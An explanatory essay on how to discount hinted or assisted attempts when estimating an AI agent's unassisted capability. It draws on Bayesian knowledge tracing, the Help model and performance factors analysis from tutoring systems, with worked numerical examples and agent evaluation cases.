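# How to discount assisted attempts when estimating what an AI agent can do alone

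## What an assisted success can and cannot show

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools, such as a web browser or a command line, to carry out tasks in many steps. Developers and outside researchers evaluate agents by setting them tasks and counting how many they complete. Sometimes they also help by giving the agent a hint, a list of subtasks or part of the solution, or by letting a person choose among the actions it proposes. Tutoring systems, which set students problems and offer hints, produce the same mixture of aided and unaided results, and their designers have worked on how to score it since the 1990s. In both fields, the goal is usually to estimate unassisted competence, which is the probability that the agent or student succeeds on a given kind of task with no help.

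*Memphis* (Ahmed and Khalil, 2026) simulates a job in which an agent directs two workers in Cairo by chat. The agent has 7,000 Egyptian pounds and two shifts to deliver as many USB desk lamps as it can. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol was tested on five versions of the simulated city, and on one of them it delivered nothing. In the first 15 minutes, it turned down five folding stands and five clamp arms for the lights because they looked expensive. On the last day, it had the workers strap lights to water bottles, which held them too low to light a page. In a separate trial of the same version, with a one-page hint added to the instructions, Sol delivered nine lamps. Across the five versions, it averaged 1.0 lamps without the hint and 9.2 with it.

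The nine lamps are good evidence that Sol, working alone on a similar job (say in another city with other parts), could direct two people, get lights wired and deliver them on time. They are much weaker evidence that it would buy the stands. The hint included a warning that earlier managers had refused to buy stands at 150 to 220 pounds and then lost hours on bottles and rulers, and Ahmed and Khalil had added advice of this sort after watching Sol's own mistakes in an earlier simulator. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, given the same hint, rose only from 2.2 lamps to 4.6. The two models are roughly level without the hint (Sol averaged between 1.0 and 2.4 lamps in successive rounds of testing), but Sol is far ahead with it. Some of that gap may come from the different software in which the two ran, and some probably comes from how well the hint suited Sol, which has nothing to do with what either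 model can do alone.

### Why evaluators help at all

Evaluators most often assist an agent because unaided success is too rare to measure. Suppose a task has five steps and an agent passes each with probability 0.3. It completes the whole task about once in 400 runs, so an evaluator who does fifty runs will most likely see only failures. If the evaluator instead prepares a starting point before each step and runs the agent twenty times from each, the hundred short runs yield about six successes per step, and multiplying the five success rates gives an estimate for the whole task. *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities* (Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues, 2024) examines this milestone method and another in which a person guides the agent and the guided result is used as a proxy for independent performance.

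The multiplication depends on the agent doing no better from the states it reaches in real use than from the prepared ones. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) calls this the transport assumption, and tests from prepared states do not check it. It fails if an agent does better at step four because it remembers how it got there. An agent may instead do worse because its own mistakes in earlier steps have left its files disorganized. The assumption still holds in that case, since its purpose is to put an upper limit on risk, but the multiplied estimate is too high.

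Evaluators also help because they want to know how far an agent is from succeeding and what it lacks. In *SciResearch-Eval*, Weston, Torres Contreras and Gongora (2026) gave agents hints about a laboratory measurement to distinguish not thinking to do something from being unable to do it. In *Memphis*, the hint was also useful because a hinted success proves that the task is possible in the simulator.

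In the Cognitive Tutor, a student who cannot find the next step can ask for a hint, and then for another if the first was not enough. The Andes tutor usually has three hints per step, according to *Are Self-explaining and Coached Problem Solving More Effective When Done by Pairs* (2008). The last hint in such a series, called the bottom-out hint, states exactly what to enter. Although these hints are designed to teach rather than to measure, a tutoring system still has to decide after every step whether the student is ready to move on.

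### Three effects of help

Help usually raises the chance of success on the attempt at hand, but not always. In *Actor, Judge, or Teacher?* (2026), a one-line reminder to consider dependencies among a task's requirements changed the success of six models by between −2.8% and +5.2%. An evaluator who discounts every hinted success by a standard amount will therefore sometimes discount a success that the hint did not contribute to.

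A request for help is evidence that a student can't do the next step alone, since a student who can see the step has little reason to ask. *Enhancing a Student Productivity Model for Adaptive Problem-Solving Assistance* (2022) cites work on the ASSISTments mathematics tutor that found a significant negative correlation between hint requests and test scores. Requests can also reveal difficulties that don't show up as errors. In the Andes study, students working alone and students working in pairs did not differ reliably in their error rates, but those working alone requested more than twice as many hints. They could ask for a hint where they would otherwise have got a step wrong. Some requests reflect only habit, though, because cautious students ask about steps they could have managed.

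Help may also leave the solver more competent after the attempt than before. The evidence from students is mixed. *Student Log-Data from a Randomized Evaluation of Educational Technology* (2018) summarises an experiment in which the average effect of asking for a hint was negative for the first two hints on a problem and positive for the final one. Agents often can't learn this way because the evaluator clears their memory before each trial. Even when memory carries over, it may not help. In *The Agent's First Day* (2026), Fu, Mei and colleagues gave an agent a day of simulated office work, told it which checkpoints it had missed, and let it write down lessons. The next day they gave it the same types of task with new details. With GPT-4o, the agent's score fell from 0.42 to 0.36, though a current model might well learn more. A rule that expects students to improve through hints needs a term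 for learning, but an evaluator of agents without memory should set that term to zero.

A request for help can serve as evidence only if the solver decides whether help arrives. Sol received its page whether it wanted it or not, and receiving such imposed help carries no information about the solver. With on-demand help, the solver's choice is informative. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) proposes evaluations of this type for agents, with a user standing by to assist on request. Many tutors also give a hint automatically after a wrong answer. *Measurement of Ability in Adaptive Learning and Assessment Systems* (Bolsinova, Deonovic and colleagues, 2022) points out that in this design the first answer determines whether a hint appears, so the hint adds nothing to what the error already showed. When hints are on demand, hint use is a separate random variable,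 and each problem has four possible outcomes (right or wrong, with or without a hint) instead of two.

### What the help consists of

An agent given a hint still has to turn the information into action, but how much work remains varies enormously between "consider the dependencies" and a bottom-out hint. A list of subtasks removes the planning. A partial solution, or a start from a prepared milestone, removes large parts of the work, so success gives no evidence about whether the agent could do those parts. *InnovatorBench* (2025) gave agents the full solution to a research problem. The agents only had to implement the method, and their coding ability still limited how well they did. Such a result measures execution, and discounting it does not turn it into a measure of discovery.

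Unlike a hint, an extra attempt gives the agent no part of the solution. If an agent succeeds on one try in ten, the probability that at least one of ten independent tries succeeds (its pass@10) is about 65%. METR (2026), a research organisation that measures what AI agents can do, suggests treating best-of-n, where one keeps the best of several attempts, as part of the method for drawing out an agent's ability. That seems right if the agent or an automatic check can tell which attempt worked, but if a person chooses, the success depends partly on that person's judgement. Longer reasoning is similar to extra attempts in this respect. Weston and colleagues found that Claude Opus 5.5 still went badly wrong at its default reasoning setting when told the right strategy, but largely recovered at a higher setting with no hint. Estimating what an agent can do alone therefore requires first stating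 how many attempts and how much reasoning it is allowed.

### The price of assistance

The discount for assistance is how much less an assisted success counts than an unassisted one when estimating what a solver can do alone. The simplest model for quantifying it assumes that a solver either has a skill or lacks it. The likelihood ratio of a result is its probability if the solver has the skill, divided by its probability if the solver lacks it. Multiplying the prior odds of the skill by this ratio gives the new odds. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, and a ratio below 1 lowers them. Because ratios multiply, their logarithms add, so the logarithm is a natural measure of how much evidence one result contributes. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues use this logarithm to weigh each failed run from a prepared state.

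Now some invented numbers. A solver with the skill succeeds unaided with probability 0.9, and a solver without it with probability 0.2. (In Bayesian knowledge tracing, a standard model of student learning, the 0.2 is the guess probability and the missing 0.1 the slip.) An unaided success has a likelihood ratio of 0.9 / 0.2 = 4.5. Suppose that an imposed hint raises the two probabilities to 0.95 and 0.6. The ratio for a hinted success is 0.95 / 0.6 = 1.58, and on the log scale

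ln 1.58 / ln 4.5 = 0.46 / 1.50 ≈ 0.31.

The hinted success provides about 31% as much evidence as an unaided one, so it would take more than three such successes, on separate problems, to match one unaided success.

Nearly all of this loss of evidence occurs because the hint raises the success rate of solvers who lack the skill from 0.2 to 0.6. If the hint had raised it only to 0.3, a hinted success would have kept 77% of the evidence. With a bottom-out hint that lets 95% of unskilled solvers and 99% of skilled ones succeed, it would keep about 3%. The loss therefore depends on how much the hint helps solvers who lack the skill, which evaluators rarely measure.

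Now suppose the solver can choose whether to see the hint. A solver with the skill asks for it with probability 0.2 and one without the skill with probability 0.6, and the hint works as before. A request followed by success has probability 0.2 × 0.95 = 0.19 with the skill and 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 without, a ratio of 0.53. The success therefore counts as evidence against the skill, a discount of more than 100%, because the request is stronger evidence of weakness than the hinted success is of strength. For the same reason, an unaided success is stronger evidence of the skill when the solver could have taken a hint and didn't. Its ratio is 0.72 / 0.08 = 9, provided that solvers who decline the hint succeed at their usual unaided rates.

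The table starts from even odds, at which the expected unaided success rate is 0.55.

| Result | Likelihood ratio | Probability of the skill | Expected unaided success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided success, hint on offer | 9.0 | 90% | 0.83 |
| Unaided success, no hint on offer | 4.5 | 82% | 0.77 |
| Success with an imposed hint | 1.58 | 61% | 0.63 |
| Success after requesting a hint | 0.53 | 35% | 0.44 |
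| Unaided failure, then success with an imposed hint | 0.20 | 17% | 0.32 |

The last row, with an unaided failure and a hinted success, follows the same pattern as Sol's record in the city where it first delivered nothing. The unaided failure has a ratio of 0.1 / 0.8 = 0.125, and the hinted success multiplies that by only 1.58. If the evaluator reported only the hinted trial, a reader would estimate 61% instead of 17%.

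### Three simple rules

Most scoring in practice is cruder than a likelihood ratio. Under a no-credit rule, which Bolsinova and colleagues describe as the common way of handling hints in models of ability, an assisted success counts as a failure. For requested hints, the rule is right to treat the success as evidence against the skill but overstates that evidence. In the example, an assisted success has a likelihood ratio of 0.53, while a failure has one of 0.125. For imposed hints, the rule is wrong because the solver never had the chance to succeed alone. Excluding those trials would lose a little evidence, but that is better than scoring them as failures, which adds false evidence against the skill.

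A full-credit rule ignores the help, on the assumption that it made no difference to anyone who lacked the skill. That assumption is sometimes reasonable. METR's (2024) guidelines for testing AI models let evaluators repair "spurious" failures, such as those caused by a truncated prompt or by an agent not knowing the current date, and even count the repaired runs as successes. A failure for lack of a task-specific hint still counts as real. The difference is whether one fix, such as a sentence added to every prompt, would work for almost all tasks. METR called its recommendations informed guesses that it had not tested experimentally, but the distinction is sensible, and most of the Cairo page is task-specific.

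Partial credit gives an assisted success a score between zero and one. Averaging a score of 0.31 into a record lowers a strong solver's estimate and raises a weak solver's, whatever the hint contained. This differs from giving the success 31% of the weight of an unassisted one. A fixed credit also assumes that the same help benefits every solver equally. In *Memphis*, Sol gained 8.2 lamps from one page of advice, while Opus gained 2.4.

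## Bayesian knowledge tracing: a hint request counted as an error

Tutoring software often applies the no-credit rule inside Bayesian knowledge tracing (BKT). *Knowledge tracing* (Corbett and Anderson, 1994) introduced this model, which uses a student's right and wrong answers to estimate which skills the student has learned. Neural networks have since predicted answers more accurately, but BKT is still influential, according to *Foundational ASSIST* (Worden, Heffernan and colleagues, 2026). BKT's parameters have plain meanings, so it is easy to see the assumptions behind a rule about hints and the effect of changing it.

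### The model and its update

*Modeling Student Knowledge* (Corbett, McLaughlin and Scarpinatto, 2000) describes how Bayesian knowledge tracing (BKT) works in the Cognitive Tutors, a family of programs that teach programming and mathematics. About 150 American schools were using the algebra and geometry versions in 1999–2000. The tutor divides a subject into small rules, such as dividing both sides by a to solve aX = b for X. For each rule, a student is in one of two states, learned or unlearned. The model leaves out forgetting, so a learned rule never becomes unlearned. Nobody can observe the state directly, so the tutor keeps a running probability, p, that the student has learned the rule. Once p reaches 0.95 for every rule in a section of the course, the student moves on.

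Each rule has four parameters:

- Initial knowledge (L) is the probability that the student has learned the rule before the first chance to use it in the tutor.
- Learning (T) is the probability that a student who hasn't learned the rule does so at any one opportunity.
- Guess (G) is the probability of a right answer from a student who hasn't learned the rule.
- Slip (S) is the probability of a wrong answer from a student who has.

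Corbett and his colleagues estimated the model's parameters by fitting it to the records of a representative group of students. The tutor then adjusts them for each new student, based on how many errors that student has made so far.

After each answer, the tutor updates p in two stages. It first uses Bayes' theorem to work out how likely it is that the student already knew the rule:

after a right answer, p′ = p(1 − S) / [p(1 − S) + (1 − p)G]

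after a wrong answer, p′ = pS / [pS + (1 − p)(1 − G)]

This is the same as multiplying the odds by a likelihood ratio. The tutor then allows for the chance that the student has just learned the rule:

new p = p′ + (1 − p′)T

T is the same whether the answer was right or wrong, so the second stage always raises the estimate a little.

This example uses a rule with initial knowledge 0.4, guess 0.2, slip 0.1 and learning 0.1. If the student solves the first problem unaided, p′ is 0.36 / (0.36 + 0.12) = 0.75, and the learning step raises it to 0.775. If the student asks for a hint and the tutor scores that as an error, p′ is 0.04 / (0.04 + 0.48) = 0.077, and the learning step raises it to 0.169. The tutor could instead score the success that followed the hint, using a guess and slip that apply only to hinted answers. With a hinted guess of 0.6 and a hinted slip of 0.05 (the same hint as in the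 earlier invented example), p′ is 0.38 / (0.38 + 0.36) = 0.514, and the learning step raises it to 0.562.

That last calculation applies when the hint is imposed. If the student chose to ask for it, and students ask 20% of the time with the skill and 60% without it, as in the earlier example, p′ is only 0.260.

| First problem | p after the answer | p after the learning step | Further unaided successes needed to reach 0.95 |
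|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided success | 0.750 | 0.775 | 2 |
| Success with an imposed hint | 0.514 | 0.562 | 2 |
| Success after requesting a hint | 0.260 | 0.334 | 3 |
| Hint request scored as an error | 0.077 | 0.169 | 3 |

Scoring a hint request as an error gives a much lower estimate than the one in the row above, which uses the same evidence more carefully. But the student has to solve three more problems either way. A few unaided answers outweigh one badly scored hint, and a tutor can always set another problem.

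### Why only the first response counts

A Cognitive Tutor doesn't accept wrong actions, so every completed step ends with a right one. A stuck student can ask for hints, which start with a reminder of the goal and end with the exact answer. Students who know the rule and students who don't therefore finish a step with the same answer, but their first responses are much more likely to differ.

Standard BKT accepts only right and wrong answers, so it has no way to record a first response that is a request for help. Maniktala, Chi and Barnes note in *Enhancing a Student Productivity Model for Adaptive Problem-Solving Assistance* that most early work on knowledge tracing either ignored hints or labelled taking one as an incorrect response. The incorrect label is usually the more accurate choice, since students mostly ask about what they don't know. It also stops a student from reaching mastery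 by clicking through to the bottom-out hint on every step.

The convention ignores whatever the student does after asking for a hint. In the example, the estimate drops to 0.169 both for a student who needs only a reminder of the goal before working out the step and for one who copies the last hint. If both keep asking, their estimates settle at the same low level, even if the first student completes fifty steps with nothing but reminders. *Properties of the Bayesian Knowledge Tracing Model* (van de Sande, 2013) derives a formula for that level, (1 − G)T / (1 − G − S), which gives about 0.11 here.

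It is less clear how much this reduces accuracy. *Knowledge Inference*, a set of lecture slides from the University of Pennsylvania, covers a related model that estimates when a student learns a skill. Adding responses after the first improved that model very slightly, and not significantly. Some hint requests are also poor evidence. Over several semesters, Maniktala and colleagues found that students using a logic tutor would request a hint, ignore it and finish the problem anyway. They also tested the number of requests as an input to a program that predicts which students need help, and every method they used to select useful predictors dropped it.

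The harsh rule is reasonable for a tutor because underestimating a student leads to some extra practice, while overestimating moves the student on without the skill. For an evaluator who wants an upper limit on what an AI agent can do, the dangerous mistake is underestimating, and scoring every assisted success as a failure makes that more likely.

### Separate parameters for help

In *Does Help Help?*, Chang, Beck and colleagues (2006) extended BKT with the Help model, which gives each of the four parameters one value for when the student has received help and another for when they have not. The model separates two effects that are mixed together in a single hinted success. One is the boost to the current attempt, which they call scaffolding and which shows up in the guess and slip parameters. The other is lasting learning, which shows up in the learning parameter.

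Chang and colleagues' data came from the Reading Tutor, which listens to children read aloud and uses speech recognition to accept or reject each word. In the 2002–03 school year, 360 children aged six to eight read about 1.95 million words to it. Chang and colleagues treated each English word as a separate skill and counted a word as a success if the recogniser accepted it. The children themselves asked for most of the help. The table compares the estimated parameters with those of ordinary BKT, which ignored help.

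| Parameter | Help model, with help | Help model, no help | Ordinary BKT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial knowledge | 0.278 | 0.660 | 0.618 |
| Guess | 0.944 | 0.655 | 0.689 |
| Slip | 0.009 | 0.058 | 0.056 |
| Learning | 0.088 | 0.083 | 0.077 |

The scaffolding effect is large. A child who doesn't know a word gets it accepted 94% of the time with help and 66% without. The unaided figure is high for a guess, presumably because the recogniser accepts many misread words. The teaching effect is statistically reliable but tiny. For unknown words, 200 encounters with help would produce about one more learned word than 200 without.

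These figures give only a rough estimate of how much to discount a helped success, because they are averages over about 3,000 words. An unaided success has a likelihood ratio of 0.942 / 0.655 = 1.44, and a helped success has 0.991 / 0.944 = 1.05. On the log scale, the helped success provides about 13% as much evidence as the unaided one. This comparison omits the difference in initial knowledge, which is the most informative part of the table. The children already knew 66% of the words they met without help and only 28% of the words they got help with.

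If a child gets help with a word on first meeting it and then reads it correctly, the model's estimate of the probability that the child already knew the word is 0.29 before the learning step. The estimate is 0.74 for a child who read the word correctly without help and 0.25 for one who misread it without help. So on first encounters in the Reading Tutor, scoring a helped success as an error would have been nearly right. Help gave the answer away so often that a correct reading was weak evidence that the child knew the word, and the estimate mostly reflected the child's need for help.

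On later encounters, the Help model uses a help request only to choose between the two sets of parameters, not as direct evidence that the student lacks the skill, according to the University of Pennsylvania slides. A child who asks about a word on the tenth encounter therefore doesn't lower the estimate by asking. In the running example, suppose a student takes a hint on every problem and succeeds every time, with a hinted guess of 0.6 and slip of 0.05. The estimate passes 0.95 on the sixth problem, although the student has solved none alone. This inference is sound if the evaluator imposed the hints, because a solver without the skill would succeed six times running in fewer than one case in twenty. It is unsound if the student asked for all six, and the model should then include the probability of asking with and without the skill, as in the third row of the earlier table.

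### Evidence that help hurts

*Does help help?* (Beck, Chang and colleagues, 2008) compared this approach with two other ways of judging the Reading Tutor's help. One built experimental trials from the tutor's records. The other, learning decomposition, estimates how much one kind of practice contributes to learning relative to another. Both found that help made children do worse, while the Bayesian approach found that it helped with the current attempt and also produced lasting learning. Beck and colleagues considered the Bayesian approach the strongest of the three.

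In a simulation based on the 2006 estimates, a child reads a word successfully on the next unaided encounter about 75% of the time if the child had help on the first encounter, and about 85% of the time if not. A researcher who compared only these two figures would conclude that help does harm, although help slightly increases learning in the simulation. The gap arises because children got help with words they were less likely to know already.

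That is a good reason to model initial knowledge and help together, but it doesn't prove that the Help model's estimates are causal. A child who asks for help with a word may, for example, be more tired than one who doesn't, or generally slower to learn new words, and a single learned-or-unlearned state can't capture such differences. Chang and colleagues offered their method as a cheaper alternative to controlled experiments and left open whether the two would agree. An evaluator of AI agents can avoid most of this problem by assigning hints at random.

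The Help model also predicted slightly worse than ordinary BKT, which ignored help. Chang and colleagues divided the children into two groups, fitted both models to one group and predicted the other group's reading. The correlation between predicted and actual performance was 0.135 for the Help model and 0.144 for ordinary BKT. Both correlations are low, but individual responses are hard to predict. Even when Chang and colleagues let a model look ahead at the answers, with some limits on how it could change its predictions, the best possible correlation was 0.5.

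On the children whose data they had used for fitting, the order reversed, with 0.201 for the Help model and 0.197 for BKT. This is a sign of overfitting: with eight parameters for each of roughly 3,000 words, the model had fitted some of the noise. Chang and colleagues suggested estimating one scaffolding effect and one teaching effect for all words together. Anyone who discounts an AI agent's hinted attempts faces the same choice between a separate discount for each task and a single one for all tasks. A single discount needs far less data, but it is wrong for any task where the hint gives away unusually much or little.

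A similar extension did improve predictions for students learning to run experiments in simulations. In *Incorporating Scaffolding and Tutor Context into Bayesian Knowledge Tracing to Predict Inquiry Skill Acquisition*, Sao Pedro, Baker and Gobert (2013) found that a model that accounted for the scaffolding each student had received predicted individual students' performance better than ordinary BKT. The two results don't conflict, since whether the extra parameters improve predictions depends on the amount of data per skill and how much the help matters.

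### A penalty of one half

Maniktala and colleagues later turned the Help model's estimates into a fixed discount. They work on Deep Thought, a tutor in which undergraduates build logic proofs. Before each step, a program predicts whether the student is about to need help and, if so, offers the next statement to derive. An earlier version gave full credit for steps that students completed with these hints, and it too often predicted that students who had received hints didn't need more. The researchers suspected that the hinted steps had made those students look like experts.

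They halved the credit for a hinted step. The tutor uses records of earlier students to rate how close a partial proof is to an efficient solution. If a step raises the rating from 81 to 87, the gain is 6. If the student used a hint for that step, the new version counts a gain of 3 and records the rating as 84. The penalty applies only if the student uses the hinted statement in the proof, not if they request a hint and ignore it.

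They gave two reasons for choosing a half. First, in the Help model, the estimated probability that a student already knows a concept roughly halves when the student receives help. (In the 2006 estimates it falls from 0.660 to 0.278, which is 42% of the original value.) Second, a step in a proof consists of a statement and its justification, and the hint supplies only the statement.

The first reason doesn't really support the penalty. Initial knowledge is lower with help because children got help with words they didn't know, so the figure describes what they knew before the attempt, not how much a helped success is worth. It is also a poor guide to hints that the tutor offers unasked, because the student didn't choose to seek them. The second reason is better because it concerns what the hint leaves for the student to do, but half of the information may not account for half of the difficulty.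 If the hard part of a proof is seeing which statement to aim for, a student who only justifies a statement has done much less than half the work.

In a controlled study with 73 students, those who received hints from the new version finished their training about half an hour sooner than a control group and did better on a test afterwards. This is evidence that the whole system works, but only weak evidence about the penalty, because the control group received no unrequested hints and Maniktala and colleagues had also changed the predictor's training data and the way it matched proofs to earlier ones. A penalty of a third or two thirds might have worked as well.

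### Whether the data can settle the parameters

Any discount derived from BKT depends on the guess and slip parameters, and researchers have long disagreed about whether students' answers are enough to determine them. Beck and Chang (2007) pointed out in *Identifiability* that very different parameters can produce exactly the same learning curve, meaning the share of students who answer correctly on the first problem, the second and so on.

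van de Sande explains why. After j earlier problems, the share of students who answer correctly is

1 − S − (1 − S − G)(1 − L)(1 − T)^j

The slip probability determines the level the curve approaches, and the learning probability determines how quickly it gets there. But guess and initial knowledge appear only in the product (1 − S − G)(1 − L), so a higher value of one can offset a lower value of the other. Students may do fairly well at the start because many know the rule or because the answers are easy to guess, and the curve looks the same in both cases.

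The running example shows how much this matters. The three parameter sets in the next table all have a slip of 0.1 and a learning rate of 0.1. They give identical curves, with 48% of students right on the first problem and 52% on the second. The fourth column compares a hinted success with an unaided one on the log scale, keeping the hinted guess at 0.6 and the hinted slip at 0.05.

| Initial knowledge | Guess | p after one unaided success, before the learning step | Evidence from a hinted success, relative to an unaided one | Students right on both of the first two problems |
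|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.53 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0% | 43% |
| 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.75 | 31% | 36% |
| 0.16 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 57% | 28% |

A researcher who fitted only the curve could therefore report that a hinted success counts for nothing, or that it counts for more than half as much as an unaided one, and averaging over more students would not show which was right.

The last column shows how to resolve the ambiguity. If nobody can guess, the same students tend to get both problems right, so a larger share of the class does so than when guessing is common and successes are spread more evenly. Individual sequences of answers therefore contain information that the average curve loses. van de Sande concludes that the problem disappears when the full model is fitted to each student's sequence, as long as the data include both right and wrong answers, and he therefore recommends fitting by maximum likelihood.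 Doroudi and Brunskill (2017), in *The Misidentified Identifiability Problem of Bayesian Knowledge Tracing*, go further and argue that Beck and Chang had not found a true identifiability problem. *Tracking student progress in a game-like learning* (2016), however, treats the ambiguity as a major practical problem with no known general solution.

The mathematical reply seems right, but it applies only when there is plenty of data. With forty students, the difference between 36% and 28% in the last column is about three people. Adding separate parameters for helped attempts makes the shortage of data worse, because only those attempts can be used to estimate them. The usual fitting method, expectation maximisation, can also stop at a local optimum rather than the best solution overall.

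One response is to restrict the parameters in advance. Beck and Chang proposed Dirichlet priors, which pull the estimates towards values the researcher considers plausible. This makes the estimates more stable, but where data are scarce, they mostly reflect the researcher's judgement. Others set hard limits. van de Sande shows that guess (G) and slip (S) must add up to less than 1, since otherwise a right answer would lower the estimate of the student's knowledge. The learning rate must also stay below 1 − S / (1 − G). He notes that Baker, Corbett and Aleven (2008) used a stricter rule, keeping guess and slip each below one half.

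These limits rule out absurd models but don't distinguish between sensible ones, since all three rows of the table satisfy them. The stricter rule of one half is unsuitable for hinted answers, because the guess probability after a bottom-out hint should be close to 1. The Reading Tutor's guess probabilities, 0.944 with help and 0.655 without, both break that rule but satisfy van de Sande's conditions.

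Baker, Corbett and Aleven also tried letting guess and slip probabilities vary with the situation. A very quick wrong answer, for instance, may be more likely to be a slip. According to the University of Pennsylvania slides, they first estimated how likely each recorded answer was to have been a guess or a slip, given the student's next two answers. A right answer followed by two wrong ones was probably a guess. They then trained a model to predict those probabilities from the student's behaviour up to that point, and used its predictions in the ordinary BKT formulas. The method predicted much better than ordinary BKT in Cognitive Tutors for middle-school mathematics, algebra and geometry, but much worse in one for genetics and in the ASSISTments mathematics tutor.

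The first stage of that method is useful even without the second, because it applies directly to a hinted success. An evaluator learns more from two further problems attempted without help than from any refinement of the discount for the hint. In the running example, a student who succeeds with an imposed hint has a 49% chance of not having known the rule. That chance falls to 13% if the student then solves the next two problems unaided, and rises to 98% if the student fails both.

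## Performance factors analysis: assisted practice as a separate count

Performance factors analysis (PFA) counts a student's past successes and failures on each skill and uses logistic regression on those counts to predict whether the next answer will be correct. The effect of a hinted success on the prediction depends on which count includes it and how much weight that count has. Unlike Bayesian knowledge tracing, PFA doesn't treat each skill as either learned or unlearned. Pavlik, Cen and Koedinger (2009) proposed PFA in *Performance factors analysis*, partly because nobody had used knowledge tracing for actions that need several skills at once.

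### From counting practice to counting results

PFA grew out of the additive factors model, which itself extends item response theory (IRT), a family of models that put each person's ability and each item's difficulty on one scale. The additive factors model adds a term for practice:

log-odds of success = θ + β + γn

The log-odds of a probability p is ln(p / (1 − p)), which is 0 when p is 0.5. θ is the student's ability, β is the easiness of the skill, n is the number of times the student has practised it, and γ is the gain from each practice. n includes every earlier practice, whether the student's answer was right or wrong.

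PFA splits n into successes, s, and failures, f, each with its own weight:

log-odds of success = β + μs + ρf

If a task needs several skills, the model adds up these terms across all of them. The original version uses the student's record in place of θ, so a tutor can make predictions for a student without an estimate of their ability.

PFA gives the probability that the student gets the next problem right. If that problem comes without help, this probability is the student's unassisted competence. According to *Module 2*, an online lesson on knowledge tracing, PFA has no other measure of how much skill a student has. Bayesian knowledge tracing gives the probability that the student has learned the skill, so the two outputs aren't interchangeable. Meng, Zhang and Lin (2026), in *One Mastery Threshold Does Not Fit All Knowledge Tracing Models*, applied a pass mark of 0.80 to both models on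 data from the ASSISTments mathematics tutor. Under Bayesian knowledge tracing, 89% of the students' practice sequences met the mark, compared with 33% under PFA.

The success weight μ and the failure weight ρ each combine two effects. An attempt may teach the student something, and its result is evidence of what the student already knew. Both effects raise μ, but they move ρ in opposite directions, so ρ can be positive or negative.

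*Predicting Performance During Tutoring with Models of Recent Performance* (Galyardt and Goldin, 2015) treats negative weights as a warning sign, since practice should make students better. That is reasonable if the weight is meant to measure learning. But an AI agent without memory doesn't learn from its attempts, so a failure is only evidence about its ability, and the failure weight should be negative.

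### The same record under different counts

Suppose a skill has an easiness of −1.0, a success weight of 0.3 and a failure weight of 0.05. A student with no record has a 27% chance of success. Each success multiplies the odds by 1.35, and each failure multiplies them by 1.05.

The student now has three unaided successes, two hinted successes and one failure. Under the no-credit rule, which Bayesian knowledge tracing usually follows, the hinted successes join the failures:

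−1.0 + (0.3 × 3) + (0.05 × 3) = 0.05

This is a probability of 0.51. The table gives the alternatives, including a separate count for hinted successes with a weight of 0.15.

| Treatment of the two hinted successes | Log-odds | Predicted chance of success | Weight relative to an unaided success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left out | −0.05 | 0.49 | 0% |
| Counted as failures | 0.05 | 0.51 | 17% |
| Counted separately, weight 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.56 | 50% |
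| Counted as successes | 0.55 | 0.63 | 100% |

Counting the hinted successes as failures gives a higher prediction than leaving them out because the failure weight is positive. In this example, learning from a failed attempt raises the prediction more than the failure, as evidence of weakness, lowers it. If the failure weight were −0.2, counting the hinted successes as failures would give 0.33, leaving them out would give 0.43, and counting them as successes would give 0.57. The same no-credit rule is therefore much harsher when the failure weight is negative.

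These comparisons keep the weights fixed. A researcher who moved hinted successes into the failure count would normally refit the model, and the new failure weight would be a compromise between the weights suited to failures and to hinted successes. Predictions for a typical student might hardly change, but the model would overrate students who simply fail and underrate those who succeed with a hint. A separate count avoids this if there are enough hinted successes to estimate its weight.

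### A count for being told the answer

Chi, Koedinger and colleagues (2011) added a separate count of this kind in *Instructional Factors Analysis*. Their data came from Cordillera, a physics tutor that converses with students in ordinary language. At each step, Cordillera either asked the student for the next move or supplied it. For example, it might ask which principle to use to find a rock's velocity, or tell the student to use the definition of kinetic energy. The choice was random, so the help was imposed on students rather than requested by them.

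A step that the tutor supplies has no right or wrong answer, so it fits neither of PFA's counts. Chi and colleagues gave these steps a count of their own, t, with a weight ν:

log-odds of success = θ + β + μs + ρf + νt

All the models include the ability term θ because it improved predictions. The data had 19,301 points from 64 students, who each worked through seven problems and about 300 steps. The table compares four models that use the logarithm of each count, which fitted better than the plain count. Lower values are better for both measures in the table. The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) measures fit with a penalty for extra parameters, and prediction error is the root mean squared error on data held back from fitting.

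| Model | BIC | Prediction error |
|---|---|---|
| Additive factors, ignoring steps the tutor supplied | 9,037 | 0.4459 |
| Additive factors, counting them as practice | 9,058 | 0.4456 |
| PFA | 8,461 | 0.4236 |
| Instructional factors analysis | 8,321 | 0.4211 |

Most of the improvement comes from separating successes from failures, which cuts the error by about 0.022. Counting supplied steps separately cuts it by a further 0.0025. Adding those steps to the additive factors model's practice count did not help significantly.

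Chi and colleagues repeated the comparison with eight ways of counting practice, and instructional factors analysis outperformed PFA every time (p = 0.012). Their test treats the eight comparisons as independent, but all eight use the same students. The p-value therefore shows only that the ranking doesn't depend on which of the eight counting methods is used.

Instructional factors analysis also predicted new students better than the additive factors model, with an error of 0.417 against 0.461. That comparison did not include PFA, so it is unclear how much the separate count contributed. On a test after the training, its advantage was only marginally significant (p = 0.069 for prediction error), and the additive factors model was slightly ahead under one way of counting.

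For the skill of applying the definition of kinetic energy, the fitted weights on plain counts were 0.083 for a success, 0.032 for being told and −0.214 for a failure. The weight for being told was about 39% of the weight for a success. The additive factors model can only give all three the same weight, which was 0.011.

The 0.032 presumably reflects mostly what students learned from the explanation, since being told at random is no evidence about the student. Using it as the value of a hinted success would be a mistake, because a success with an imposed hint would also provide some evidence of skill. For an agent without memory, the weight for being told should be zero.

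### Why fitted hint effects come out negative

When students choose when to ask for hints, hints often have a negative weight in logistic models, even though a hint doesn't remove knowledge. This is usually a selection effect, as with the words in the Reading Tutor, because students tend to ask for hints on material they know less well.

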